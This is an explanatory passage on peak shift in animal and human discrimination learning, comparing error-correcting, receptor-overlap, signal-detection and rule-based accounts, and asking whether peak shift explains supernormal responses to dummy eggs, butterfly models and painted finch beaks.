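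Birds trained with S+ alone would also reach 1 at S+, and that would be their peak. The error-correcting rule therefore predicts a higher peak after discrimination training, which Spence's subtraction could not predict. The size of the predicted increase depends on the width used in the formula. For lights 12 nanometres apart, as in Weiss and Weissman's experiment, the formula gives a peak 21% above the response at S+ with a width of 15 and 42% above it with a width of 20. They measured 33% to 80%.

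The rule also does better with two rewarded lights. Learning stops once the two together have raised the response to 1, because no error remains. For lights 10 nanometres apart, the response halfway between them is 1.05, close to the slight rise that Kalish and Guttman found. With lights 30 nanometres apart, however, their pigeons' gradients had two separate peaks, which a width of 15 would merge into one. A narrower width would keep the peaks separate, but matching the height of Weiss and Weissman's peaks requires a broader one.

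Livesey and McLaren report that more complete versions of such models, which combine basic generalization with a learning rule based on prediction error, can fit gradients after discrimination training very accurately in a variety of situations.

The simplified version does not predict that peak shift fades with long training. Inhibition catches up with excitation as errors shrink, so the shift should grow until learning is complete and then stay the same. Terrace's pigeons, however, showed a shift after 15 sessions and none after 60. The rule can still account for this if generalization narrows with practice, which *Learning to avoid aposematic prey* (Lynn, 2005) treats as well established. Halving the width of generalization from 15 to 7.5 nanometres reduces the predicted shift from about 8 nanometres to 1.5. But the elements in the model have a fixed breadth, so this narrowing is an extra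 assumption.

For stimuli far from the training stimuli, Blough's model makes much the same prediction as Spence's. A light of 490 nanometres activates almost none of the elements whose weights have changed, so the response is close to zero. Ghirlanda and Enquist object that nobody knows what the elements are in a real animal, which Blough himself called "unfortunate", and that his model as published can't account for intensity gradients. They think it could if realistic receptor activity replaced his elements.

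### Overlap between patterns of receptor activity

Ghirlanda and Enquist start from the sense organ and score a stimulus by its overlap with S+ minus its overlap with S−. To find out how this score changes beyond S+, they draw a straight line through the two training patterns of receptor activity, s⁺ and s⁻, and move along it:

s(x) = x·s⁺ + (1 − x)·s⁻

At x = 0 the stimulus is S−, at x = 1 it is S+, and at x = 2 it lies as far beyond S+ as S+ lies from S−. The score can be written as s·(s⁺ − s⁻), and inserting s(x) gives

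d(x) = ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖²·x + s⁻·(s⁺ − s⁻)

The first term is x times the squared distance between the training patterns, and the second is a constant. A squared distance is always positive, so the score rises at the same rate all along the line and never levels off.

Suppose an organ has two receptors, and S+ causes activity of (0.6, 0.4) while S− causes (0.4, 0.6). The squared distance between these patterns is 0.08 and the constant is −0.04, so the score is 0.08x − 0.04. This gives −0.04 at S− (x = 0), 0.04 at S+ (x = 1) and 0.12 at x = 2, where the pattern is (0.8, 0.2). The score keeps rising until x = 3, where one receptor is fully active, the other is silent and the score is 0.20.

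The two activities add up to 1 in all these patterns, so the rise does not require more total stimulation. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose testing this with two white lights. An animal would learn to respond when the left light is dim and the right one is bright, but not when the left is bright and the right is dim. The experimenter would then make the left light even dimmer and the right one even brighter, keeping their total brightness constant. Ghirlanda and Enquist's model predicts that responding would keep rising, as it often does when a sound gets louder.

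Wavelength works differently, because a receptor in the eye reacts most to one wavelength and less to those on either side. As the light moves from 560 to 550 nanometres and beyond, receptors tuned to shorter wavelengths become more active, but those that reacted most to S+ become less active. The patterns of activity trace a curve through the space of possible patterns, and the curve soon bends away from the straight line through S− and S+, so the score rises at first and then falls.

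The model also explains why birds with no S− on the colour scale don't show a peak shift. Ghirlanda and Enquist relate overlap to distance by the formula

a·b = ½(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − distance²)

where ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ measure how intense the two stimuli are. If all the lights are equally intense, overlap depends only on distance, and no light can overlap with S+ more than S+ itself does. If one light is more intense, it can overlap with S+ more than S+ overlaps with itself. The same score therefore behaves like a measure of similarity on a dimension such as hue, and quite differently on a dimension such as loudness.

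With many evenly spaced receptors and Gaussian tuning, the score for each wavelength is again a difference between two Gaussians, with inhibition as strong as excitation. If the overlap has a width of 15 nanometres and the S− is at 560 nanometres, the score peaks just below 540, where Hanson's birds pecked most. The table compares the predicted shifts for each S− Hanson used.

| S− (nanometres) | Spence, k fixed at 0.5 | Simplified error-correcting model | Overlap model |
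|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 560 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| 570 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 590 | 0.5 | less than 0.1 | 1.0 |

All the shifts are in nanometres. The error-correcting model and the overlap model both put them in the order Hanson found, but Spence's theory with a fixed k does not. The overlap model's close match to Hanson's peak at 540 nm shouldn't count for much, because a different width would have moved the model's peak and a pigeon's colour receptors are not evenly spaced.

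Strictly, the score only ranks stimuli, but Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that doubling it might roughly double the response. On that assumption, responding at the peak in the 560 example would be nearly twice that at S+, somewhat above the largest increase that Weiss and Weissman recorded. The model also leaves out learning, so it cannot predict the effects of long training or errorless training.

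Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that tilted lines are a problem for their model. Gradients for line angle look like those for wavelength. But two lines at different angles share only a small region near the centre, so they stimulate mostly different receptors, whether the angle between them is 20 degrees or 60. Overlap in the eye therefore can't explain why a pigeon responds more to a line 20 degrees from the training line than to one 60 degrees away. The abstract patterns that Wills and Mackintosh used raise a similar doubt. The relevant overlap may lie deeper in the nervous system, in cells that respond to angles or shapes, but then the model loses the advantage of starting from known receptors.

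The best evidence for the model comes from intensity gradients, but it is mixed. Rats trained with noise behaved as the model predicts. However, most of the pigeons that Ernst and colleagues trained with lights of different brightness had a peak in their response gradients, which the model does not predict.

### Avoiding a mistaken identity

The theories above describe mechanisms, whereas Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak shift discrimination learning as a mechanism of signal evolution*, ask what an animal gains by preferring an unfamiliar stimulus. They answer using signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertainty. When S+ and S− resemble each other, a stimulus near S+ might be S−. A more extreme stimulus, farther from S−, is less likely to be S−, so choosing it reduces the risk of a mistake.

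Lynn argues that an inexperienced animal may be uncertain which response is right for each of two stimuli even when it can tell them apart perfectly well. In his model, S+ and S− each have a bell-shaped curve along the dimension, and the animal is unsure how to respond where the curves overlap.

How quickly the risk falls depends on the shape of the curves. Let them be Gaussians of equal width w, centred on μ₊ and μ₋, and let p₊ and p₋ be how often the animal meets each kind. The odds that a stimulus x belongs to S+ are p₊ times the height of the S+ curve at x, divided by p₋ times the height of the S− curve. The logarithm of these odds is

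ln(p₊/p₋) + [(x − μ₋)² − (x − μ₊)²]/2w²

When the squares are multiplied out, the x² terms cancel, leaving

ln(p₊/p₋) + (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − m)/w²

where m is the midpoint between the two centres. The log-odds are therefore a straight line in x, like the logit of the simplest classifier. With centres at 550 and 560, a width of 15 and both kinds equally common, the chance that a light belongs to S+ is about 56% at 550 nanometres, 66% at 540, 75% at 530 and 95% at 490.

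Whether an animal should respond also depends on the payoffs. Lynn's formula adds up the average payoff from accepting S+, missing it, accepting S− by mistake and correctly ignoring it. The animal does best by setting a threshold and responding to everything on the S+ side of it. In his main example, the centres are two standard deviations apart, and the loss from accepting S− equals the gain from accepting S+. If three quarters of the stimuli are S−, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation from the midpoint towards S+, and the animal accepts 67% of S+ stimuli and 6% of S− stimuli. If only a quarter are S−, the best threshold is equally far from the midpoint towards S−, and the animal accepts 94% of S+ stimuli and 33% of S− stimuli. Making S− more painful, such as by adding a shock, would move the threshold away from S−, as making S− more frequent does.

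Lynn developed this model to explain how birds learn to avoid bad-tasting, brightly coloured prey. Older learning models predicted that a bird would attack the same number of these prey, or fewer, when they were more common. In three experiments with artificial prey, birds attacked more. Lynn's model predicts an increase up to intermediate abundance, because when bad prey are rare, a bird risks little by attacking readily but meets few of them. The results support the idea that animals weigh risks in roughly this way, although none of the three experiments measured peak shift. Earlier evidence that bears more directly on gradients comes from Blough's *Generalization gradient shape and summation in steady-state tests* (1969), which found that pigeons' gradients around one or two rewarded wavelengths were consistent with a statistical decision account.

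If peak shift comes from uncertainty, reducing the uncertainty should reduce the shift. *Flowers help bees cope with uncertainty* used a peak-shift test to find out whether scent made bumblebees surer about the colours of artificial flowers. The bees showed less peak shift when the flowers were scented. An error-correcting model might also explain this result, since scent could take over some of the learning that would otherwise go to colour. But the bees also learned the colours more easily with scent, which fits better with reduced uncertainty.

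This account also fits the fading of peak shift with long training, if practice narrows the curves. Once their width has shrunk to 3 nanometres, a 550-nanometre light has a 99.6% probability of belonging to S+, so a bird gains almost nothing by preferring 540 nanometres.

This account doesn't fit responses to more distant wavelengths. If the animal uses a fixed threshold, it should respond equally to everything well beyond it. If its responding instead follows the odds, it should prefer 490 nanometres to 540. But Hanson's birds pecked much less at 530 and below. Lynn and colleagues themselves describe peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference, so the straight line can't be the whole explanation.

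Small changes to the assumptions, such as making the S− curve wider than the S+ curve, are enough to produce a limit. The x² terms then no longer cancel, so the log-odds follow a curve with a peak. With widths of 15 for S+ and 20 for S−, the chance that a light belongs to S+ is highest near 537 nanometres, at about 64%, and falls to 17% at 490. There is some reason to expect this difference in widths, because Staddon argues from his idea of competing activities that gradients of inhibition should generally be less steep than gradients of excitation.

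Another possibility is that the animal allows for stimuli that are neither S+ nor S−. Suppose both curves have a width of 15 again, and every wavelength has the same chance of signalling something else, set at one tenth of the S+ curve's peak height. The probability of S+ then peaks at around 64% near 532 nanometres and is below 1% at 490. If the animal had only two categories, it would have to treat a large difference from S− as good evidence for S+, however little the stimulus resembled S+.

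### Fading out and rising on

All of these theories can produce a peak shift near the training stimuli, so finding one there does little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ for stimuli further from the training stimuli. A response that depends on similarity to familiar stimuli falls towards zero as new stimuli resemble them less, while one that depends on a weighted sum of measurements keeps rising in the direction from S− to S+.

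An experiment that Jenkins and Harrison published in 1960 shows the fading for pitch. They rewarded pigeons for pecking during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during silence. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that the pigeons did not respond significantly more to tones far from 1,000 hertz than to silence. Pigeons that had learned only that sound means food should have pecked during those tones too.

Which pattern appears depends on how the stimulus reaches the learner as well as on the learning rule. Blough's rule made the response fade when each element reacted to a limited range of wavelengths. The same rule can produce weights of 3 and −2 when applied to the raw activity of the two receptors, with S+ at (0.6, 0.4) and S− at (0.4, 0.6). These weights give the correct responses of 1 and 0 to the training stimuli, but the response rises to 2 for receptor activity of (0.8, 0.2) and 3 for (1, 0).

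Ghirlanda (2002) reaches a similar conclusion in *Intensity generalisation* after comparing several models. He finds intensity data hard to reconcile with the idea that generalization depends on similarity or distance. Several simple models can account for both intensity and other dimensions, as long as their inputs resemble what the sense organs register.

Many learners probably combine the two patterns, with some inputs that fade outside a familiar range and others that keep growing. Their response to an extreme stimulus would then depend on which inputs carry the most weight, and a test close to S+ might not reveal which ones do. In an animal, the growing inputs stop growing when the receptors reach their maximum activity, but a weighted sum of numbers with no such maximum can rise indefinitely.

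## Peak shift in people and the part played by rules

People often produce open-ended gradients, whereas the gradients of pigeons trained on hues peak close to S+. Livesey and McLaren list examples from earlier experiments with positions, pitches, lifted weights, brightness and tilted lines. Several of the experimenters called their results peak shift, although responding never declined at the extremes.

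This is probably because people turn the difference between S+ and S− into a rule, such as "the bluer, the better", which is called rule-based generalization. In similarity-based generalization, a person's response to a new colour depends on how closely it resembles S+, perhaps reduced by its resemblance to S−, as when inhibition is subtracted from excitation.

### From similarity to a rule

Livesey and McLaren used colours whose difference was hard to name. In their first experiment, 32 people learned to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, so each colour served as the S− for the other. Between colour trials, participants sorted unrelated patterns of shapes, which made it harder to compare one green with the next. By the end of training, they were right on only about two thirds of the colour trials. They were then tested without feedback on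 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue.

In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the training colours and fell towards the ends of the range. By the last third, it was highest towards the ends. Seeing the whole range had presumably made it obvious to people how the training colours differed. Very broad generalization by similarity could also produce this later pattern, but that would require the same people to generalize narrowly at the start of the test and broadly by the end.

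In a second experiment, Livesey and McLaren asked people after the test how the two training colours had differed. Of the 74 who had learned the task well enough to be included, 42 answered correctly, and they had open-ended gradients from the start. The other 32 began with a peak two steps beyond the training colours and lost it as the test went on.

This is good evidence that one person can generalize in both ways. It is weaker evidence that naming the difference causes the change, because the people who could name it had also done better in training. Jones and McLaren (1999), whose experiment Livesey and McLaren describe, came closer to testing the cause. After normal training with two brightnesses of green, people could state the rule and were most accurate at the extremes. With half as much training, or less reliable feedback, most people couldn't state the rule and accuracy peaked near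 the training stimuli, but these people had also learned less overall.

### Knowing a rule without using it

Lee and Livesey instead helped students find a rule and then made it hard for some of them to use. The students sorted pictures of nine coloured circles, supposedly made by two artists. One artist's circles might be slightly bluer and larger, and the other's slightly greener and smaller. A hint told each student to attend to colour or to size. In the test, one group could apply the hinted rule to every picture. For the other group, half the pictures varied only in the feature that the hint had left out, so the rule helped little or not at all with those. The analysis covered 184 of the 279 students and excluded those who had missed the hinted difference or learned too little.

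In the group that could always use its rule, accuracy rose towards the extreme pictures. The students also rated how typical each picture was of the artist they had chosen, and these ratings fell as accuracy rose. Broad similarity can't easily explain why they were most accurate on the pictures they considered least like the ones they had seen.

The other group did best one step beyond the training pictures, even though this comparison used only pictures that the rule fitted. The drop from there to the extremes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.037, with a threshold of 0.033). When Lee and Livesey split the trials by the preceding picture, they found a shifted peak after pictures on which the rule had been little help, but not after pictures on which it had worked. Yet 77 of the 89 students in this group chose the correct rule when offered two versions of it afterwards. Lee and Livesey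 thought of the split only after seeing the data, so someone needs to repeat the experiment. If the result is confirmed, people can know a rule and still fall back on similarity when the rule has just been little help.

### An average that describes nobody

Experimenters usually report a group's average curve, which can have a shape that no individual's curve has. *Perceptual variability* (Zaman, Chalkia and colleagues, 2020) traces warnings about this back to 1931. Suppose half the people in an experiment judge by similarity to S+, and half follow a rule that makes their ratings rise steadily away from S−. The ratings below are invented.

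| Position relative to S+ | 1 step towards S− | S+ | 1 step beyond | 2 steps beyond | 3 steps beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity half | 84 | 90 | 84 | 66 | 44 |
| Rule half | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Average | 67 | 75 | 77 | 73 | 67 |

The average response peaks one step beyond S+ and then declines, as in an ordinary peak shift, even though everyone in the similarity half responds most at S+ and everyone in the rule half responds most at the edge. The average peak moves because, between S+ and the first step beyond it, responding falls by 6 points in the similarity half and rises by 10 in the rule half.

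Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, looked for such a mixture in real data. In one experiment, an aqua circle (S+) came with a shock three times out of four, and a slightly greener or bluer one (S−) never did. People then rated how likely a shock was for 11 hues and reported the rule they had used. Among the 33 people trained with both circles, the average rating was highest one step beyond S+, on the side away from S−, and fell significantly by the end of the range. Fourteen of them reported a rule such as "the bluer, the more likely", and their ratings were highest on that same side of S+. Another 18 reported judging by similarity. Their ratings peaked around S+, and only one of them had a clearly shifted peak.

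The result depends on the proportion of people of each kind. In a companion experiment, people predicted whether a vending machine would deliver a snack, and 34 of the 46 trained with both colours reported a "bluer" or "greener" rule. The average showed no significant peak shift. If three quarters of the people in the invented example followed the rule, the average would keep rising to the last step.

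Averaging may not explain the whole shift. The rule-followers' ratings rose steeply between S− and S+ but were nearly flat beyond S+, as if they had sorted the colours into "green" and "blue". Ratings that are flat beyond S+ can't move the average peak outwards. The similarity group's average was also slightly higher one step beyond S+ than at S+. This difference was well within chance, but testing a larger group might show that it is real. Averaging can't explain the pigeons' results, because each of Weiss and Weissman's birds had a peak beyond S+.

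People also seem to differ from pigeons in how the distance between S+ and S− affects peak shift. Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, trained three groups with an S− two, four or six steps from S+ on a blue-green scale. The average peak moved less when S− was closer to S+, whereas in Hanson's pigeons it moved more. Earlier studies of people had found both patterns.

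A statistical model then used the shape of each participant's curve to classify 69 of the 157 as following a rule, 69 as judging by similarity and 19 as apparently guessing. The estimated probability of following a rule rose from about 42% for the easiest pair of colours to about 66% for the hardest. Livesey and McLaren had used a difficult pair to discourage rules. The difference may be that their participants sorted patterns between colours, while those in the 2024 experiment could compare each colour with the one before.

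### Judging against the average

Adaptation-level theory offers another explanation of peak shift. It assumes that people keep a running average of the stimuli they have met, called the adaptation level, and judge each new one against it. In training, the average lies halfway between S+ and S−, and people learn to respond to stimuli a certain distance to one side of it. The test adds other stimuli, which move the average, and the preferred stimulus moves with it.

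If the test range is centred on S+, the average drifts towards S+, and the strongest response moves beyond S+ by up to half the distance between S+ and S−. The theory therefore predicts a larger shift when S− is further from S+, as Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues found.

A lopsided test range can reverse the predicted shift. Thomas and colleagues (1991) trained people to respond to the second in a series of 11 light intensities but not to the fourth. The subtraction theory predicts a peak below the second intensity, but the peak moved up, towards S−. Bizo and McMahon (2007) found a similar shift when they varied how long a red square stayed on the screen. Short durations are useful in these experiments because they are hard to describe in words, although people can count to time them.

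Gallaghar, Provost and Bizo (2020), in *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, used shorter durations, from about 0.25 to 1.55 seconds, to make counting harder. In one condition, 24 students had 32 training trials in which the tenth of 11 durations was S+ and the eighth was S−. They then had 66 test trials covering all 11 durations equally. The average position was 9 in training and 6 in the test, so the average of everything was

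(32 × 9 + 66 × 6)/98 = 6.98

The students had learned to respond one step above the average, so adaptation-level theory predicts their strongest response at 7.98, while the subtraction theory predicts it above 10. The observed peak was at 9.09, so it had shifted from S+ towards S−, but by much less than adaptation-level theory predicts.

That figure is the mean position of all the responses, not their peak. Only one test duration was longer than S+, so responses spread evenly around S+ would still have had a mean below 10, because the test range cut off the longer durations. This probably explains some of the apparent shift towards S−.

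The same students also learned to respond to a line at 55 degrees from the horizontal (position 8, S+) and not to one at 65 degrees (position 10, S−). Their mean response was at position 6.62, a shift away from S−. Gallaghar and colleagues then gave 24 new people the same task but suggested that they think of the line as a clock hand and ask what time it showed. Their mean was 7.87, almost exactly at S+.

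A line at 55 degrees points roughly where a minute hand stands at six minutes past the hour. Someone who remembers it that way has a fixed reference, which a series of flatter lines in the test can't shift. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups took part in separate experiments and the first had also done three other tasks, but Thomas and Thomas had reported the same effect of clock instructions in 1974. Describing a stimulus in words can therefore shift responding outwards or keep it in place, depending on whether the words describe a relation ("bluer") or one particular stimulus ("six minutes past").

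### Patterns that resist description

If rules hide a simpler process that people share with pigeons, the process should be easier to see when no rule comes to mind. The abstract patterns on which Wills and Mackintosh's pigeons showed a shifted peak suit this test, because it is hard to describe the difference between two of them with a word such as "bluer". *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension* reports that people's gradients on these patterns had a similarly shifted peak. Aitken (1996) also obtained shifted peaks, by turning a task that normally gave open-ended gradients into one of fast reactions, in which the discrimination was incidental to what people were trying to do.

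These results make a shared process plausible, but similar curves can have different causes. Lee and Livesey point out that a cautious rule, such as choosing the artist whose circles are "mostly small, but not too small", would also produce a peak just beyond the training stimuli. Human peak shift may well have several causes, including learning by similarity, mixtures of people using different rules, and a moving standard of comparison.

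### How far a rule reaches

A learner that has learned a relation extrapolates further than one that relies on similarity. In Livesey and McLaren's experiment with different greens, the people who could name the difference between the colors kept classifying correctly at the ends of the range, where the others at first did worse.

A rule still works only where its terms apply. Livesey and McLaren deliberately ended their first test range at greenish yellow and greenish blue. If the range had continued to orange and purple, they would have expected accuracy to fall even among people using the rule, because "yellower" and "bluer" would no longer describe the colours well.

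A rule can also extend a response to stimuli beyond S+ without making it stronger. A person who thinks "blue means shock" should expect a shock equally from every blue, as the nearly flat ratings beyond S+ suggest. Only a graded rule, "the bluer the color, the more likely the shock", would make the most extreme blue produce the strongest expectation.

S− also gives rules a direction. Of the 34 rule-followers whom Lee, Hayes and Lovibond trained with both colours in the vending-machine experiment, 32 reported a rule pointing away from S−. Another 73 people saw only S+, a single aqua circle, and so had no evidence about which way to extrapolate. Even so, 43 of them reported a directional rule, and 35 of those chose "greener", possibly because many people in this experiment associated green with "go".

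## Whether peak shift explains supernormal responses

Naturalists recorded wild animals preferring artificial objects to natural ones about twenty years before Hanson published his pigeon experiment. In both cases, the animals responded most to something more extreme than what they normally met. Hanson knew which lights his birds had seen and which had brought food, but nobody had trained the wild animals, so their responses are much harder to explain.

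### Butterflies and eggs

Male grayling butterflies chase passing females before courting them. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his students dangled model butterflies from a rod and line on a sandy site in the Netherlands and recorded which ones the males pursued. *Butterfly eyespots II. Tinbergen and the Grayling* (2018), a naturalist's account of the work, reports that males more often pursued models that were larger than normal or that danced or tumbled, while shape hardly mattered. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite the original 1942 report for the finding that the darker the model, the more often males chased it.

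The colour of the models did not affect the chase, although graylings can see colour. Tinbergen long believed they were colour-blind, but *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) explains that the same butterflies, when looking for food, strongly preferred yellow and blue and ignored the reds, greens and 30 shades of grey that had all set off a chase. The chase depended on only a few features, which Tinbergen calls sign stimuli, and one could make up for another. Painting a gliding white model dark improved it as much as making it flutter.

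Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, on sand or gravel. Koehler and Zagarus (1937) offered them dummy eggs with black speckles on a white background, and the birds preferred these to normal eggs. The evidence is thin, since they tried no other dummies of this kind, and Laven (1940) describes their paper as a preliminary report on the first full summer of observation.

Tinbergen and Booy reported in 1937 that the shape of an egg affected whether a herring gull would incubate it, but that blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well. Red eggs were the only exception. The gull would start to sit down on one, then peck hard at it, as if the shape set off one response and the colour another.

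Baerends and Drent's group in Groningen did find preferences for colour and shade. *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, an overview of their research, covers twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. When the group put two grey dummy eggs on the rim of a nest, gulls consistently chose the lighter one, but they didn't reliably prefer white to darker shades. In colour tests, they preferred green to brown, although brown was the most common background colour of real eggs. They also preferred dummies with more and smaller speckles.

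The two groups' results are compatible, because a gull that will sit on either of two eggs may still prefer one of them. Choice tests can also make a small difference look large. Suppose one egg's pull on a gull averages 100 and another's averages 110, and each varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 5. The gull would choose the second egg about 92% of the time, although its pull is only 10% stronger on average. A consistent preference for a dummy is therefore poor evidence that the dummy has a much stronger effect.

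### The case for a common mechanism

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that peak shift and supernormal responses do not differ in principle. They find that patterns of generalization look much the same whether an animal has learned a response or inherited it. In their view, both biases arise when a stimulus that calls for a response lies close to one that doesn't.

For an inherited response, natural selection takes the place of the trainer. A plover that looks after its eggs leaves more young than one that ignores them or tends stones, so selection favours birds that respond strongly to eggs and weakly to the ground around them. If no plover ever lays a white egg with black speckles, selection has not shaped the birds' response to one, and that response depends on how their response to natural eggs happens to generalize.

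Ghirlanda and Enquist apply their overlap score to the plovers by treating the natural egg as S+ and the nest background as S−. A simple version needs only two receptors, one receiving light from the shell between the speckles and the other from a speckle. Suppose the nest background activates both receptors to 0.5, while a natural egg activates the first to 0.6 and the second to 0.3. The score is again the overlap with S+ minus the overlap with S−.

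| Egg | Shell | Speckle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark shell, pale speckles | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.10 |
| Plain, same shade as the nest | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Natural egg | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| Natural egg with more contrast | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| White shell, black speckles | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |

The receptor values are invented, but the eggs would rank in the same order with any values that make the shell lighter than the nest and the speckles darker than it. A white egg with black speckles, like the dummy that the plovers preferred, gets the highest possible score. The score also yields predictions that Koehler and Zagarus did not test. Plovers should prefer a natural egg to a plain one that matches the nest, and should prefer that plain egg to a dark one with pale speckles. Ghirlanda and Enquist accept that their explanation is provisional until somebody offers plovers a wider range of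 eggs.

### The missing S−

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the S− before the animal responds, but for a wild animal, a theorist usually picks it afterwards, knowing which dummy the animal preferred. The nest background is a reasonable choice for a plover. It works less well for herring gulls, which often line their nests with grass and other plants, so their preference for green over brown eggs doesn't look like a shift away from the nest. Brown stones or driftwood could be proposed as the S− instead, but a theory that allows a new S− for each result explains very little.

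The theory would be easier to test if researchers specified the S− in advance. If the S− is the nest background, for instance, plovers that have long nested on dark shingle should favour paler eggs than plovers that have long nested on white sand. If both populations preferred the same dummy egg, the nest background would be a poor candidate for the S−.

Individual experience can't supply the S− for every supernormal response, since some of the underlying responses need no experience. Tinbergen describes a male stickleback that grew up without ever seeing another of its kind. It reacted to models with a red belly, a threatening posture or a swollen abdomen just as normal males do. Any S− for these reactions would have to lie in the history of the species, where nobody can observe it.

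Other responses that look inherited may be partly learned. Seitz (1940), reviewed by Tinbergen, found that a male cichlid fish reared alone would court something as simple as a silvery ball, while males reared with other fish never courted a model, however accurate. Adult gulls have also had many chances to learn about eggs, nests and stones, so their preferences might reflect ordinary discrimination training as well as inheritance, and ethologists who tested wild adults could not separate the two.

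Some supernormal responses may not need an S−. Many involve an egg that is larger or brighter than usual, and size and brightness behave like intensity dimensions. In Ghirlanda and Enquist's model, greater intensity can raise the response even if S+ is the only stimulus that matters. The model uses the same formula for this case and Hanson's, but a response that would occur without an S− doesn't count as peak shift.

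The grayling's response to darker dummies is harder to explain without an S−. A darker dummy reflects less light and should therefore excite the butterfly's light receptors less. If the score depended only on those receptors, it would rise as the dummy got darker only if there were an S− brighter than a female, perhaps pale sand or the sky. But cells deeper in the visual system that respond to darkening could have the same effect without an S−, so the grayling doesn't show whether an S− is needed either.

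Some supernormal effects also seem too large to be peak shifts. In 1958 the zoologist Dietrich Magnus reported that males of another butterfly, the silver-washed fritillary, were drawn to a flickering imitation of wingbeats. Their response kept increasing as the flicker rate rose far above that of a real female, up to about the fastest flicker their eyes could follow. In Hanson's pigeons, the peak was only about as far from S+ as S− was, in the opposite direction. This difference can't be due to choice tests exaggerating a small preference, because it is in how far the preferred stimulus lies from the natural one. If flicker rate behaves like an intensity dimension, the difference is less of a problem for Ghirlanda and Enquist, who expect open-ended gradients on such dimensions.

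Tinbergen explained responses to dummies by adding up sign stimuli. In his account, darkness, movement and closeness add to a single total, and a larger total gives a stronger response. A dummy darker than a real female could then draw a stronger response without any S−. However, adding up features doesn't explain why extra darkness should count for more than natural darkness, or why darkness counts and paleness doesn't. One possible reason is the need to distinguish females from other things, in which case the explanation would again involve an S−.

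More of a feature does not always have a stronger effect. Tinbergen and Kuenen gave young thrushes cardboard "parents" with two heads of different sizes. On a body 4 centimetres across, the nestlings aimed their open beaks at a head of 1 centimetre rather than one of 3 centimetres. On an 8-centimetre body, they aimed at the larger head. The response depended on the size of the head relative to the body, and it had a peak on that scale. An inherited response can therefore have a limit like the one in Hanson's experiment. Whether a response has such a limit may depend on the kind of dimension rather than on whether the response is learned or inherited.

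### Experiments with a known S−

Lynn and colleagues gave bumblebees a task resembling Batesian mimicry, in which a species gains by looking like another that has something it lacks, as when a flower without nectar resembles one that has plenty. The bees foraged among two kinds of artificial flower with easily confused colours, one more rewarding than the other. Lynn and colleagues varied how common each kind was, how its colours were distributed and how much reward it gave. These changes led the bees to prefer new colours that they were less likely to mistake for those of the less rewarding kind.

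The bee experiment links peak shift to a supernormal preference more directly than the observations of wild birds do, because the experimenters knew the unrewarded stimulus (S−), the mimic, and changed its properties. The bees came to prefer a flower that differed more from the mimic than the usual rewarding flower did. However, this preference was learned, and a bee's inherited preferences might have a different cause.

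Zebra finches provide an example from courtship. A young male learns from his parents what the two sexes look like, a process called sexual imprinting, so his mother can serve as S+ and his father as S−. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a 1995 study by Vos in which males preferred a beak colour that differed from their father's even more than their mother's did.

Ten Cate, Verzijden and Etman (2006) took this further by painting the parents' beaks, so that the experimenters controlled how mother and father differed. The sons later preferred females whose beak colour was more extreme than their mother's, in the direction away from their father's. An inherited liking for a particular colour can't easily explain this, because the preference depended on how the parents were painted. The same group trained zebra finches to tell songs apart, and reported in 2007 that the birds responded very differently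 to new songs depending on what they had learned.

The finch experiments are the best evidence that peak shift can produce a preference for exaggerated features in mate choice. The finches received no food for correct answers, and they encountered the S− as part of an ordinary upbringing. But they learned the preference, so the experiments don't show whether selection can produce the same bias in an animal reared alone.

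Ghirlanda, Jansson and Enquist (2002) trained chickens to peck at an average female human face but not at an average male one, or the other way round, and then tested them with a series of faces running from one sex to the other and beyond. The chickens' preferences closely matched those of university students asked which faces they found attractive. The researchers concluded that people's preferences may come from general properties of nervous systems, without a special adaptation for judging faces.

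This striking result comes from an experiment with only six chickens. It shows that discrimination training is enough to produce such preferences in a bird that has no reason to care about human beauty. It can't show that people acquire theirs in the same way, because two different processes may rank a short series of faces in the same order. People could instead have an inherited preference that happens to favour the same exaggerated features. Stronger evidence would require changing which faces people learn to tell apart and checking whether their preferences shift as the chickens' did.

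### How a bias can change a signal

If animals prefer slightly exaggerated signals, the organisms that produce them should benefit. Lynn and colleagues point out that peak shift leads flower visitors to favour rare but easily distinguished variants of a rewarding species over its average form when signals are easily confused. A plant whose flowers differed a little more than average from an unrewarding mimic would get more visits and might leave more seeds. If the difference was inherited, the average flower would become less like the mimic over generations.

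The bees would not need to inherit a preference for the new colour, since each generation could learn one from the flowers it met. The more distinctive flowers would not need to hold better nectar either. *Generalization and the evolution of symmetry preferences* (Enquist and Johnstone, 1997) discusses a similar possibility for symmetrical displays. Animals might favour symmetry because it indicates a healthy signaller, but the preference might also be a by-product of how they recognize things.

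Warning colours could evolve in the same way, through avoidance instead of preference. Gamberale and Tullberg found in the 1990s that domestic chicks that had learned to avoid a larva avoided larger ones even more strongly, and Gamberale-Stille and Tullberg found the same for redder ones. A bad-tasting insect would then gain protection by being bigger or more brightly coloured than others of its kind.

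Peak shift should produce limited exaggeration, because the shift shrinks as the two signals move apart. The overlap model from earlier can illustrate this, with the same guessed width of 15 nanometres. If a rewarding flower starts 10 nanometres from its mimic, the bees prefer a colour 10.3 nanometres beyond the flower's. If the flowers evolve to match that colour, they are 20.3 nanometres from the mimic, and a new generation of bees prefers a colour only 6.1 nanometres further out. The next three shifts are about 4.0, 2.9 and 2.2 nanometres.

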